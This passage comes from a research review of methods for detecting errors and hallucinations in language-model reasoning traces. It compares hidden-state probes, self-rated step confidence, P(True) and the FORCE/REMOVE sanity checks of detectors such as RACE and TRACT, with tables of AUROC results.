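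Claude knew whether the final answer was right before labeling a trace, and Lu and colleagues discarded any trace whose last running label disagreed with that result. The last running label therefore always matches the answer label in the remaining traces. In traces like C in the pencil example, where two errors cancel out, the step labels can mark both errors, but the running label must end as "not hallucinated" because the answer is right.

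Two small classifiers learn to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. For each sentence, they receive a weighted average of the hidden states of its tokens, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The second classifier, which estimates the running label, also receives the step score. Its training includes a penalty for ignoring a local alarm:

penalty = max(0, step score − running score)² × (step score)²

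With a step score of 0.9 and a running score of 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.29. If the running score is higher than the step score, the penalty is 0, so the running score can stay high after a sentence that is fine in itself.

The AUROCs were:

| Model | Step score | Running score, all steps | Running score, last step | Simple average of all hidden states, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
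| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.727 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.811 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.913 |

These are good results for individual steps, and P(True), EigenScore, UQAC and Gnosis do not give verdicts on individual steps. Lu and colleagues also report that their method judged 78% of Llama's whole traces correctly, but about 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so flagging every trace as wrong would have done nearly as well. On DeepSeek-R1 8B, where about half the answers were wrong, the method's accuracy was 87.5%.

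On the Llama model, the step classifier detected only about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace, compared with more than 80% in the last third. The running score rose soon after an error but fell only after several correct steps, so a user would still see a warning for a while after the model had corrected itself.

The method needs hidden states and a label for every sentence, whereas the probes at intermediate answers needed labels only for the answers.

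### Asking a model to judge its own steps

Having the model rate each step as it goes takes fewer resources. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models solve mathematics problems and write two percentages after every step, one for that step and one for the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each flawed solution. On a separate set with human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 cases.

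| Model | Average confidence in the first wrong step | Overall confidence fell by 10 points or more at the error | Same fall at a correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ratings used only a few tokens per step but were nearly useless for finding errors. Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, to remove the effect of errors coming late, and found AUROCs from 0.500 to 0.561. The ratings may have done poorly partly because the models had no room to check a step before rating it. Podolak and Verma found that stated confidence improved when a model could reason first.

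Theron then replaced the percentages at the first error with 10% and had the model continue. Compared with a rating of 95%, this raised the share of solutions that recovered from the error by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The models could therefore use a warning even though they had failed to produce one. But a false warning, meaning a rating of 10% after a correct step, lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. If a model gained 22.5 points from each true warning and lost 22.8 from each false one, more than half of its warnings would have to be true for it to benefit.

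P(True) also fails when the model applies it to single steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, tested it on three models and three datasets and found AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53. Their own method samples 20 solutions to each problem and looks for intermediate results that the correct solutions share. It trains a small network to recognise such steps and assigns low confidence to steps that do not fit the pattern. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.81.

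The network's training examples come from solutions known to be correct. When Liu and colleagues used the majority answer instead, the AUROC on multi-hop questions fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed for Phi-4-reasoning. Llama's majority answer was often wrong, so its solutions shared the same wrong steps.

Models are better at finding an error once they know there is one. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters were told that their answer was wrong and asked to name the first faulty step. When they had written their solution one step at a time, they chose the right step or an earlier one in 36% to 90% of cases, compared with 17% to 67% when they had to quote the error from the same solution presented as continuous text. This measure favors early guesses, since a model that always named step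 1 would score 100%, but the larger models often named the exact step. The reference labels are also uncertain because they came from three Claude models that all agreed in only 68% of cases.

The models succeeded 2.7 times as often when they restarted from before the first error as when they restarted with the error still in place, so locating the error has a practical benefit. When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, they flagged about 76% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. The full procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

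Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested more directly whether step verdicts improve detection. They scored each response both as a whole and step by step, using the lowest step confidence as the step-by-step score. They counted a response as wrong if any step was wrong. Only the mathematics results concern reasoning steps, because a "step" in the conversations is the answer to one of a series of questions about a passage.

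| Judge | Mathematics, whole response | Mathematics, by step | Conversation, whole | Conversation, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama without extra training | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Llama trained as a classifier | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Judging each step separately improved the trained classifier on both tasks. In mathematics, it did not improve stated confidence and made GPT-4.1-mini much worse, perhaps because a single false alarm can lower the minimum score.

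In 60 of the 879 mathematics responses, the model reached the right answer through faulty steps, as in trace C. Stated confidence caught 5% of these when the model rated the whole response and none when it rated each step. The trained classifier caught 37% using whole responses and 60% using individual steps.

Reading the reasoning also adds computation. The traces in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,418 tokens in 16 sections. A judge that reread everything up to the end of each section would process about 37,600 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the trace, unless the software stored its earlier calculations. The best model in that test, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8% at finding faulty sections, and DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on other models'. Those models are now old. In the later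 *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 did well at both labelling steps and finding the first error, but the much smaller gpt-oss-20B did well only at labelling.

### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

A detector's name doesn't reliably indicate what information it uses. For example, *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) classifies a statement from hidden states recorded while the model verifies the statement, not from the trace that produced it. Even a detector that receives the whole trace may base its score mostly on the final answer.

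*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by editing the responses in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the true one. In the bridge example, the four steps stay the same but the answer becomes "the Brooklyn Bridge". REMOVE deletes the line that states the answer. Both edits keep the response's original label, so the bridge response still counts as a hallucination. A detector that relies on the reasoning should still tell hallucinated responses from the others.

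The test used four benchmarks, which cover tracking objects as people swap them, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and judging claims about cause and effect (CausalT5K). Five models each answered every question ten times: Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 30B and Amazon Nova Pro. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text.

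| Scorer | What it compares or measures | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | whether answers are identical | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic negentropy | how answers group by meaning | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Non-contradiction probability | whether responses contradict one another | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore consistency | similarity of wording and meaning | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity | similarity of embeddings | 0.57 | 0.57 |
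| Semantic embedding uncertainty | average similarity of pairs of embeddings | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| RACE | traces and answers | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TRACT | style and vocabulary of the traces | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The first two scorers must get 0.50 under FORCE, because every response to a question then has the same answer. RACE's low average is more surprising, since three of its four scores use the reasoning. Its individual results, with FORCE first and REMOVE second, vary greatly:

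| Benchmark | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss | Llama 3 | Nemotron | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.47 |
| Science | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Cause and effect | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 |

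Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that RACE is highly sensitive to how a response presents its answer. In another test on the science questions, they revealed each trace one step at a time, and RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared.

However, RACE is supposed to react to FORCE. One of its scores measures whether the reasoning fits the answers, and FORCE creates a mismatch only in the wrong responses. This should make wrong responses look riskier and raise the AUROC. Instead, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 8 of the 20 cases, and Zollicoffer and colleagues do not explain why. The extraction step may be responsible, because it receives the answer as an input. Given a true answer and a trace that leads elsewhere, it might keep whatever fits the answer and drop the faulty steps.

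### A simple scorer that ignores the final answer

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built TRACT, which needs no second model and reads only the text of the ten responses. It calculates 11 simple statistics in three groups:

- *Coherence* covers question marks, the number of words per step, and steps that are no longer than the one before.
- *Structure* covers whether hedging words such as "maybe" become more frequent, how much the length of steps varies, and whether one trace has unusually many steps.
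- *Content* covers how many words the traces share halfway through and at the end, and whether they keep returning to the same name.

TRACT puts the statistics on a common scale and adds or subtracts them with equal weights. It reduces the influence of coherence and content when steps average close to 28 words, because a question mark in long explanatory prose may not signal doubt.

TRACT's average AUROC was about 0.70 on unedited responses, and FORCE and REMOVE hardly affected it. That stability is partly built in, since TRACT deletes the answer announcement before it calculates anything. Its performance ranged from 0.45 for Nova Pro to 0.84 for Nemotron, both on object tracking.

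The result shows that the text of a trace contains useful evidence, but not that TRACT detects faulty reasoning. TRACT calculates one score per question from all ten responses, so the score cannot distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. Its AUROC therefore depends entirely on differences between questions, and hard questions may simply produce more hedging and more varied traces.

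Some of the evidence may still come from the answer, because REMOVE deletes lines such as "Final Answer:" but can leave a conclusion in the reasoning, such as "so the Eiffel Tower came first". One of the content statistics compares the words in the last remaining step, where such conclusions usually appear. On MATH-500, the content group alone reached an AUROC of 0.80.

A user who wants to catch wrong answers has no reason to ignore the final answer. Combining TRACT with the best of the other scorers raised average AUROC on unedited responses by 5 to 20 points over TRACT alone, depending on the model. Exact-match repetition, the simplest comparison of answers, was among the most useful scorers to combine with TRACT for all five models.

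### What the test would involve for self-assessment

The seven baselines do not include P(True), stated confidence, EigenScore or UQAC, so these results cannot show whether the methods Sun and colleagues discussed rely on the reasoning. Researchers could adapt both edits to those methods, but each method has its own difficulties.

Testing P(True) and stated confidence would mean showing the model the edited response and asking for a new judgement. FORCE works if the prompt includes the trace. If the model approved the bridge response with the answer "the Brooklyn Bridge", it would probably be relying on the answer. REMOVE would need a different question, such as whether the reasoning is sound, because P(True) requires a proposed answer.

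EigenScore would require running the edited responses through the model again to record new hidden states. Under FORCE, all the responses would end with the same words, so any remaining differences between their last hidden states would have to come from the earlier text. REMOVE would change which token comes last, so the score could change even if the reasoning had no effect on it.

UQAC starts from the tokens of the answer, so after REMOVE it would have no starting point unless researchers chose another token in the trace. After FORCE, it would calculate the probability of an answer that the model did not write. The bridge trace makes "the Brooklyn Bridge" very improbable, so UQAC would report a high risk, while responses that were already right would keep their high probabilities. UQAC could then get an excellent AUROC by detecting that the answer does not match the trace, without judging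 any step.

A judge using P(True) could exploit the same mismatch, so a good result under FORCE would not prove that either method checks reasoning. Planting a false step in a correct trace, as Mittal and Arike did, would avoid this problem.
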